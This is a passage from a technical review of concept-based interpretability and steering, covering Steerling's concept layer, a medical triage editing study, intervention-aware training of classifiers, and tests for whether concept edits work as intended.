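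The more serious problem is that about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never activated. Their kᵢ stayed near zero for the whole text, however hard the researchers pushed.

The push can still affect the text in these cases. The three parts always add up to h, so if the push changes h but not the known part, the unknown part or the residual must change instead. The text could then move toward the topic while the display shows nothing under the topic's name.

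Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to training that never included injected concepts, so the model had not learned to respond sensibly to them. Their definition of causal faithfulness requires edits to stay within what training covered, and these edits did not. The pretrained model's alignment (3.73) and concept contribution (0.851) were both close to their later values, so nobody could have told from those two figures that a third of the concepts would not respond.

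### Training the model to respond

For mid-training, the researchers prepared about 400 million tokens of text with labels for individual words instead of whole passages. In four short phases near the start, the program injected a concept's direction at the blank positions where that concept belonged and added two losses:

```
respond = −average of log k_c
express = −average of log (total probability of the words typical of c)
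```

The *respond* loss trains the concept layer to detect whatever the program injected. This loss is 4.6 when the detected value is 0.01 and 0.1 when it is 0.9. The *express* loss trains the model to write words that are much more common in passages about the concept than elsewhere. This loss is 3.9 when those words have a combined probability of 2% and 1.6 when they have 20%. The ordinary language loss stayed on to keep the text coherent, while the concept, reconstruction and independence losses were off during these phases.

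Both losses make later results harder to interpret. After the respond loss, a high value for "football" in a steered text is no longer independent evidence that the text is about football, because the model was trained to display whatever the program injects. The express loss favours typical vocabulary, and a text can contain many such words while having little to do with the subject.

After all 150 billion tokens of mid-training, the combined score had risen from 1.020 to 1.148. But mid-training also changed the data, the masking and the use of true labels, so this gain doesn't show what the two losses achieved. A shorter experiment of 10 billion tokens does, because the researchers ran it with and without the steering phases:

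| Steered text from | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| 10 billion more tokens, no steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| 10 billion more tokens, with steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final model, 150 billion more tokens | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Ordinary training alone raised the combined score by 0.068, and the steering phases added another 0.101. Surprisingly, the steering phases mainly helped the model write decent text while being steered. They produced nearly all of the rise in quality, but ordinary training alone produced most of the rise in concept strength (0.136 of 0.172). The steering phases barely lowered scores on the language benchmarks.

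The final model scored lower than the one in the short experiment. It had a different data mix and a far larger amount of ordinary training after the steering phases, which may have partly undone their effect. With 72 concepts and no margins of error, the difference could also be due to chance.

An average over many texts also hides failures. If one text is fully on topic but unreadable (2 and 0) and another is well written but off topic (0 and 2), the averages are 1 and 1 and the combined score is 1, although both texts are useless. Madsen and colleagues therefore also calculated the combined score for each text and then averaged the results. This stricter score rose from 0.843 to 0.963.

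They measured prompting only on the *pretrained* model, where it scored 1.156, just above the final model's 1.148 with steering. Mid-training raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from about 30% to 46%, so prompting probably improved as well. On the published figures, steering comes close to what prompting achieved before mid-training but hasn't been shown to beat it. The paper also doesn't give a new figure for the share of concepts that never activate, although it reports that after the steering phases the model activates the target concept in a single step.

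The instruction-tuned version, which answers requests, has no steering scores. Its training left out the respond and express losses, and its independence loss rose from 1.546 to 2.863, so its named and unnamed parts overlap more. Guide Labs uses this version in its Clarity platform, which offers users steering "without using prompts". Instruction tuning is meant to make a model do what the prompt asks, so prompting would be a much stronger alternative to steering for this version.

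### The cost in capability, and larger models

The mid-trained Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, and Llama 3 8B scored 60.0%. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling, so the gap is weak evidence of how much the concept layer lowers benchmark scores.

A better comparison comes from small models that Madsen and colleagues trained with and without the layer, the largest using up to a thousand times as much compute as the smallest. Prediction error (loss) fell with compute at a similar rate either way, and they conclude that the layer worsens prediction by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. The error fell slightly faster with the layer, but they don't count this as a benefit, because the layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, which holds the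 smallest models back and exaggerates the later improvement. At eight billion parameters, it makes up about 4%. From the small models, they predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual figure was 2.72.

All four interpretability measures also improved with compute. None of them measured steering, so these experiments don't show whether larger models respond better to edits. The larger protein models did not respond better.

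### A test on medical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to use Steerling's concepts to correct its mistakes in spotting medical hazards. A month after the model's release, they gave it 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. A doctor had written 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Three doctors decided the correct answers.

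Steerling caught 51 of the 144 hazards. For each case, the researchers then picked the 20 concepts whose values differed most between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed, and overwrote them. In the doctor-written half, the model had missed 85 hazards and caught 47:

| Edit to 20 concepts | Missed hazards fixed (of 85) | Correct detections broken (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
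| Hazard-related concepts set to a high value from caught cases | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

The edits broke more answers than they repaired, and editing random concepts worked about as well as editing relevant ones (p = 0.84). The 17 repairs came from switching hazard-related concepts off, which is odd because this should have made the model miss more hazards if the concepts meant what their names suggest.

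#### How much the edits had to do with it

Basu and colleagues attribute the result to the concept values, 99.92% of which were below 0.01. The 20 chosen concepts averaged 0.053 in caught cases and 0.051 in missed ones. Setting such values to zero removes very little, yet 42 of the 132 answers changed.

Random sampling could account for much of that. The researchers generated the original answers at a temperature of 1, which means the model picked each word at random according to its probability. They report turning this off for two of the methods they tried on another model, but not for Steerling. If the edits did nothing and the model flagged each hazard with the same 36% probability every time, a second run would "fix" about 30 of the 85 missed hazards and "break" about 30 of the 47 correct detections. The results for random concepts, 26 and 29, are close to this. Real cases differ in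 difficulty, so fewer answers should flip in practice. A fixed random seed wouldn't prevent this, because one changed word can alter everything after it. The study needed a second run with no edit for comparison, but it doesn't report one.

The scoring adds more noise. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", so an answer that recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider" counted as a miss. A change of wording could therefore look like a repaired or broken decision. With a better list of phrases, Steerling's detections rose from 51 to 62. Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw affects edited and unedited answers equally, which would keep it from biasing the comparison but wouldn't remove the noise.

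Steerling may also have had little skill to repair. It flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart, and many of its 47 "correct detections" may have been luck. One likely reason is that the test prompt told the model to act as a triage assistant, but, as Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* points out, the public model completes text and wasn't trained to follow instructions.

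#### Which model and which edit

Basu and colleagues don't say whether their copy of Steerling had been through the steering phases. It probably had, because the February release had been trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, which matches the 1.2 trillion of pretraining plus the 150 billion of mid-training. But as they describe it, their edit replaced values in the concept layer, whereas the steering phases prepared the model for a push in the earlier layers. Their test is therefore better evidence about overwriting Steerling's concepts than about the steering method that Guide Labs measured.

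They also describe the 33,732 concepts as medical, although Atlas is a general library and only about 2,700 of its concepts concern medicine. A statistical rule chose the 20 concepts for each case, and no doctor judged from the names whether they were relevant to the hazard. A clinician looking for one wrong concept to correct might have had more success, or might have found nothing suitable.

#### The same task with an opaque model

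For comparison, the researchers used three other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model that caught 65 hazards and missed 79. The table shows each method's strongest setting.

| Method | Missed hazards fixed (of 79) | Correct detections broken (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 | 0 |
| Activation patching | 16 | 5 |
| "Truthfulness separator" vector | 19 | 4 |

The last two methods are nearly the same. Both take the average difference between the hidden states of caught and missed cases and add it to the hidden state, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. At a low strength, each fixed as many answers as it broke. The autoencoder was weak. It was trained only on text from the 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its features were active for every token.

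The table is weak evidence that an opaque model was easier to correct than one with built-in concepts. The researchers calculated the successful directions from the same cases on which they tested them, and the table leaves out the harmless cases. A push that made Qwen call everything an emergency would therefore appear to fix all 79 misses and break nothing.

They also trained a probe on Qwen's hidden states that separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, and concluded that the model encodes far more information than it uses. Part of that score may come from how they assembled the cases. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in the doctor-written half, while most of the harmless cases were real messages. A probe that detected only which half a case came from would score about 0.83.

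## Training and testing a model for control

Qwen, the ordinary language model in the triage study, has no concept layer, yet Basu and colleagues changed many of its answers by adding a vector to its hidden states. Control may therefore not require an interpretable design. Experiments on classifiers suggest that an ordinary network can be trained to respond to concept edits as well as a concept bottleneck does.

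### Editing concepts in an ordinary network

A CBM's user overwrites a concept value. An ordinary network has no such value, only unnamed activations z = g(x), which its later layers f turn into the output. Laguna and colleagues edit these activations with the help of a small set of examples that have concept labels:

```
1. train a probe q to predict the concepts from z
2. find new activations z′ that minimise   λ · L_C(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′)
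3. compute the new output f(z′)
```

Here c′ contains the concept values the user wants. The second step looks for a small change to the activations that makes the probe output those values, and a larger λ puts more weight on matching them. Intervenability is the same average as for a CBM, with f(z) and f(z′) as the outputs before and after the edit.

The tester decides which edits go into that average. On animal photographs, correcting the most uncertain concepts first helped more than correcting them in random order. Intervenability figures are therefore comparable only if the testers chose edits in the same way.

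An edit can satisfy the probe and still do nothing. Suppose a chest X-ray network has two activations, z = (2, −2), and a probe for "fluid around the lung" computes the logit z₁ + 2z₂. The logit is −2, a probability of 0.12. A doctor who sees fluid wants a logit of 3, a probability of 0.95, and the smallest change that achieves this gives z′ = (3, 0). But suppose the later layers compute the score for "abnormal" as 2z₁ − z₂:

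```
before the edit:  2 × 2 − (−2) = 6
after the edit:   2 × 3 − 0    = 6
```

The probe now indicates fluid, but the score hasn't changed because the later layers don't use the direction that the probe measures. If further training changed their rule to 2z₁, the same edit would raise the score from 4 to 6.

Laguna and colleagues fine-tune the later layers for this purpose. They sample edits, compute z′ for each, and train f to give the right answer from z′. They leave the earlier layers and the probe unchanged, so the displayed concepts stay the same. The table shows the results of correcting concepts on test data.

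| Data | Ordinary network | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, complete concepts | Improves, but much less than a CBM | Close to a CBM |
| Synthetic, incomplete concepts | More accurate than a CBM | Improves more with corrections |
| Animal photographs | Improves | Better than a CBM |
| Chest X-rays | No improvement | Better than a CBM |

On the synthetic data, fine-tuning still worked with only 0.5% of the original labelled examples. A CBM trained on equally few examples did worse. On the X-rays and the incomplete synthetic task, corrections either didn't help post-hoc CBMs or made them worse.

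The X-ray networks predicted whether a radiologist's report contained any finding, using 13 other entries from the report as concepts. Although this task suits concept edits, because a confirmed disease is itself a finding, the untuned network gained nothing from them. Fine-tuning also raised the network's AUC without any edits, from 0.789 to 0.808, compared with 0.765 for the CBM. The extra labelled examples alone don't explain the rise, because two other ways of fine-tuning on the same examples lowered the AUC.

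The CBMs in these comparisons all used joint training. Koh and colleagues found that jointly trained bird models responded poorly to corrections, so an independently trained CBM might have done better in the comparisons. On the synthetic data, however, the training method made little difference.

### A network with no concept loss

Espinosa Zarlenga went further and left out both the probe and the concept loss. He took an ordinary network for the bird task with 22 concepts and assigned each concept its own neuron in the second-to-last layer. He then trained the network with the task loss and L_int, the loss after a user has corrected every concept. The program computed L_int by writing the true labels into the 22 neurons, but training never compared the neurons' own values with those labels.

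Correcting the finished network's "concepts" made it more accurate. Its neurons had also learned to predict the concepts assigned to them, with an average AUC of 80.8%. This is probably because L_int trains the label predictor on what a 1 in each position means. The ordinary task loss uses the same weights, so it pushes each neuron to produce similar values by itself.

This is good evidence that the network responds to edits because its later layers were trained on edited values, and that this doesn't require a concept loss. Training still required the concept labels, because the program wrote them into the neurons. But nothing in L_int refers to wings or beaks, so if the program had written in 22 arbitrary yes-or-no codes for the species, the network would presumably have learned to respond to those as well. A model that improves under correction has learned to use the user's corrections,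 but it may still be poor at recognising the concepts in a photograph.

The displayed concept predictions were indeed worse. The hybrid trained with both losses predicted the same 22 concepts with an AUC of 93.7%. By contrast, Sun and colleagues' encyclopedia generator detected topics almost perfectly before adversarial training, but steering it had only a weak effect. Designers who want both transparency and control have to train the model for both.

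### Steering ordinary language models

A classifier's designer can write in true labels and train on the right answers, but most people who steer a language model have only examples of the behaviour they want, from which they compute a vector. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, measured how well this works for requests at three levels of detail. In one example, the requests, from broadest to most specific, are to express autonomy, to express it through self-directed choice, and to use the word "self-authored".

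They tested 72 such concepts, spread evenly over personality, sentiment and features of language. For each concept, they had 70 pairs of training answers with and without it, and 30 test questions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the three. These are the averages for Gemma-2-9B:

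| Method | Broad | Narrower | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Vector from average differences | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained on the answer pairs | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Prompt naming the concept | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

Steering matched prompting on broad requests but fell far behind on specific ones. On the other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vector scored only about 1.0 on specific requests. The most specific level favours prompting, since a prompt can quote the required word. But many practical requests are specific, and stronger steering didn't solve the problem, as the concept score often stayed low even after the writing had been damaged.

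The vectors can also have effects that their names don't suggest. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tests the common idea that each concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. If so, a stronger push in one direction should produce more of the same concept, and adding two directions should combine their concepts. Hewitt, who earlier led the work on Backpacks, found a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks at four different strengths, including writing with negative sentiment at one of them. He also found two vectors that steered toward different tasks when used separately but toward an unrelated third task when added together.

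He found these vectors by searching for this behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens by accident. He rejects the objection that they are unnatural, because nobody has clearly defined a natural vector and vectors optimised this way steer better than averages do. He also accepts that some directions may really be linear. Even so, a user who has tested "negative sentiment" at one strength can't assume that doubling the strength will double the negative sentiment. The same applies to Steerling, which steers toward several concepts by adding their vectors in its earlier layers.

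*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* offers one explanation for such irregularities. It proposes that steering vectors mix several overlapping concepts, and that the mixture's effect depends on the text. Two vectors equally aligned with a concept may then differ in how well they steer the model.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that steering with a vector can have the opposite of the intended effect. It studied directions for properties such as correctness in question answering, and compared the labels with the probabilities that the model gave to the answers. Steering worked as labelled when the model also gave the correct answers higher probability. The effect weakened as the difference in probability shrank, and reversed when the labels and probabilities conflicted, so that a "correctness" vector could favour wrong answers.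 This conflict arises when steering is used to correct a model's mistakes, because the model gives the wrong answers higher probability.

A steering vector that changes behaviour may still not correspond to anything interpretable. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Across four methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. Some of the mismatch may come from poorly named autoencoder features rather than from the vectors.

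These models were not interpretable by design. A built-in layer such as Steerling's at least fixes which vector goes with which name, but people still have to test whether the name, the vector and the behaviour match.

### Tests for the four requirements

Response, correctness, specificity and predictability each call for different edits. The last row of the table asks whether editing is worth the trouble.

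| Test | What the tester does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct edits | Replaces wrong values with true ones | Correctness |
| Wrong edits | Replaces true values with false ones | Response |
| Random-concept edits | Changes randomly chosen concepts by a similar amount | Whether the choice of concept matters |
| Partial sequences | Corrects a few concepts at a time, in many orders | Correctness along the way |
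| Side effects | Scores what the edit should leave alone | Specificity |
| Forecasts | Has users predict each result before they see it | Predictability |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Repeats the edits on damaged or unusual inputs | Whether the other results hold up |
| Simpler alternative | Prompts a language model, or uses an ordinary classifier | Whether the edit is worth making |

The usual test is to replace a model's predicted concept values with the true ones and see whether its accuracy improves, and some models fail it. In *SL-CBM* (2026), this correction on the CUB bird dataset improved only the paper's own model and made a post-hoc CBM and another rival less accurate. The tester should count repaired and broken answers separately, because a small net change can mean either that the edits had little effect or that they repaired and broke many answers.

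Random edits are a useful comparison because any disturbance can change an answer that was nearly a tie. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a language model toward or away from social events in stories. At the highest strength, a random direction lowered the rate of such events by 7.8 percentage points. Compared with the random direction, the positive vector raised the rate by 33.9 points and the negative one lowered it by 24.9. Compared with no steering, the changes were about +26 and −33, so without the random direction the negative vector would have appeared to be the stronger of the two. One random direction is a weak comparison, though, since others might have different effects.

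Sampling a few orders of correction can miss the most harmful combinations of corrections. Verghese and colleagues tried 512 orders on the birds, which cover at most about 25,000 of some 10¹⁵ partly corrected lists, so the maximum harm may be higher than the largest they found.

To test specificity, the tester needs cases where the edit should change nothing. If two species have identical wings, correcting a wing feature shouldn't change which one the model prefers. For text, Xu and colleagues' separate ratings for fluency and instruction-following catch some side effects, but a fluent answer can still have changed in other ways. To test predictability, users can write down the answer they expect before each edit. Given Hewitt's findings, testers need to repeat this test on a language model at every strength and for every combination of concepts that users may choose.

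#### Measuring what editing is worth

For a language model, the natural alternative to an edit is to put the same instruction or fact in the prompt. The tester should try both on the same version of the model, which Madsen and colleagues did not do for the final Steerling.

Skirzyński and colleagues propose a similar comparison for classifiers, subtracting an ordinary network's accuracy from that of the corrected concept model. On their robot drawings, correcting at most one concept raised the CBM's accuracy by 7.3 points, which put it only 3.8 points above an ordinary network that needed no human effort.

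They also count the effort when a model handles routine cases and passes uncertain ones to people:

```
work saved = share of cases the model decides − average share of concepts people check
```

One of their tasks is to check whether a completed Sudoku is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. Suppose the model can decide 20% of the boards alone at the required accuracy. If people check an average of two concepts per board, and the model can then decide 40%, the work saved rises from 20% to about 33%. If people had to check six concepts per board to reach the same 40%, the work saved would be about 18%, so the corrections would take more work than they saved.

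### Testing in both directions

A model that uses its concepts should predict better when given true concept values and worse when given false ones. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) ran both tests on images of birds, animals and celebrity faces. They compared a standard CBM, a concept embedding model (CEM), and their own version of the CBM, whose training encourages the network's internal filters to form groups with similar activity.

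On the bird dataset, true concept values helped the researchers' model nearly as much as they helped the standard CBM, and helped the CEM less. When the researchers made every concept wrong, their model also lost more accuracy than the CEM did. The other two datasets showed much the same pattern. The CEM's smaller gains and losses suggest that its answers depend less on the values a user can edit, rather than that it is more robust. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between the models are weak evidence.

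A large response in both directions also has a drawback, because the model will follow a user's mistakes. Nor does it prove that the model uses the concept's meaning. With the alignment leakage that Parisini and colleagues describe, the vector that matches the truth is the better predictor, so selecting the other one would also lower accuracy. A more demanding test is to replace a crow's whole list with a tern's. A model that uses the concepts' meaning should then predict "tern", whereas one with alignment leakage might give any wrong answer. The right response is less clear for a hybrid, because its side channel still describes a crow.

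Huang and colleagues also tested unfamiliar inputs by removing the backgrounds from the photographs. The table shows the results for animals.

| Model | Concepts right, original | Concepts right, no background | Species right, original | Species right, no background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 93.3% | 90.2% | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| CEM | 94.1% | 91.2% | 77.4% | 37.1% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 93.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% | 54.2% |

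The displayed concepts remained about as accurate as before, but the CEM lost more than half of its accuracy on species. Someone who monitored only the concepts would have noticed little. Errors in the concepts may explain some of the loss, since a three-point drop in accuracy across 85 concepts means two or three more wrong entries per photograph. But after masking, the CEM predicted concepts slightly more accurately than the other two models and species much less accurately, so its vectors probably carried information about the background. To test control, the researchers would also have had to correct the concepts on the masked photographs, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did with noisy photographs.

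### An audit of 200 cases

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether correcting concepts improves a diagnostic model. It collects 200 cases with known answers, of which the model gets 150 right. Experts correct the concepts they consider wrong in each case. For comparison, a program starts from the original values and changes the same number of randomly chosen concepts by similar amounts.

| Edit | Wrong answers fixed (of 50) | Right answers broken (of 150) | Net gain | Right afterwards |
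|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 150 |
| Correct edits | 20 | 6 | 14 | 164 |
| Random edits | 12 | 9 | 3 | 153 |

A report that mentioned only the mistakes would say that the edits fixed 40% of them. The six broken answers reduce the net gain to 14 cases, or 7 percentage points. Random edits gained 3 cases just by disturbing the model, so 11 of the 14 are due to the concept:

```
(20 − 6) − (12 − 9) = 14 − 3 = 11
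```

The calculation assumes that a correct edit disturbs the model about as much as a random one. If the program made smaller changes than the experts did, the comparison would overstate the concepts' contribution.

The estimate of 11 cases is also rough. If the two kinds of edits succeed or fail independently within the 50 wrong and 150 right cases, the 95% interval is about −1 to 23, so the hospital can't rule out that the choice of concept made no difference. With 800 cases and the same rates, the estimate would be 44 and the interval about 21 to 67. Basu and colleagues had 132 hazards in the half of their data where they edited Steerling, which is few for this kind of comparison.

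If the model samples its answers at random, the hospital also needs a second run with no edits. Suppose this run fixes 10 answers and breaks 8. The 12 answers fixed and 9 broken in the run with random edits would then be mostly due to chance, not to the model being disturbed. Repeating every condition several times and averaging the results would reduce this noise.

The audit covers only final answers after one round of corrections. The hospital would still have to deliberately enter some wrong values, stop partway through the corrections, and repeat the audit on scans from another machine. It would also have to check whether its own doctors choose the same corrections as the experts.

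### Choices for the designer

If a strict bottleneck has no leakage, the answer can be traced to the displayed list of concepts, and correcting every concept protects the answer from noise in the image. The loss in accuracy depends on how much the concepts leave out. It was about 26 points in Espinosa Zarlenga's test with 22 bird concepts.

A designer can estimate this loss of accuracy in advance by training a classifier on the true concepts and comparing it with an ordinary network. If the two are about equally accurate, the designer has little reason to add a side channel. If the gap is large, the designer can look for more concepts, accept the lower accuracy, or add a side channel and test it on unfamiliar inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga asks researchers to report how their models respond to corrections as the concept set becomes less complete, which would show users where each design stops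 working.

Of the choices here, training on interventions has the best evidence for improving a model's response to corrections. It made ordinary networks, hybrids and CEMs respond to corrections that had done little before. L_int adds little training time, and Laguna and colleagues' method retrains only the later layers. Both methods need concept labels, and the training has to resemble the edits that users will make. L_int covers full correction, and L_mono, the penalty on harmful single steps, covers partial correction.

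Control can still fail when an edit erases leaked information, as it did in the jointly trained CBMs on the animal task. Training a model to respond to edits can also make its display less informative. For example, Steerling's steering losses reward the concept layer for showing whatever the program injects.

A designer who lets unnamed information through can at least measure how much the model's output depends on it. Steerling's published figure combines named and unnamed concepts. Reporting separate figures for named concepts, unnamed concepts and the residual would take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes all three.

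Even separate figures can mislead when the scores are close. Suppose the named concepts give species A a score of 5.0 and species B 4.8, and the side channel adds 0.5 to B. The side channel supplies only about 5% of the two scores combined, but it changes the answer from A to B. Debot and Marra's independence score would detect this, because removing the side channel changes the answer. Computing that score requires a second run of the model. A low score also makes a model look less transparent than its display suggests, so designers who want to advertise transparency have a reason to omit the score.
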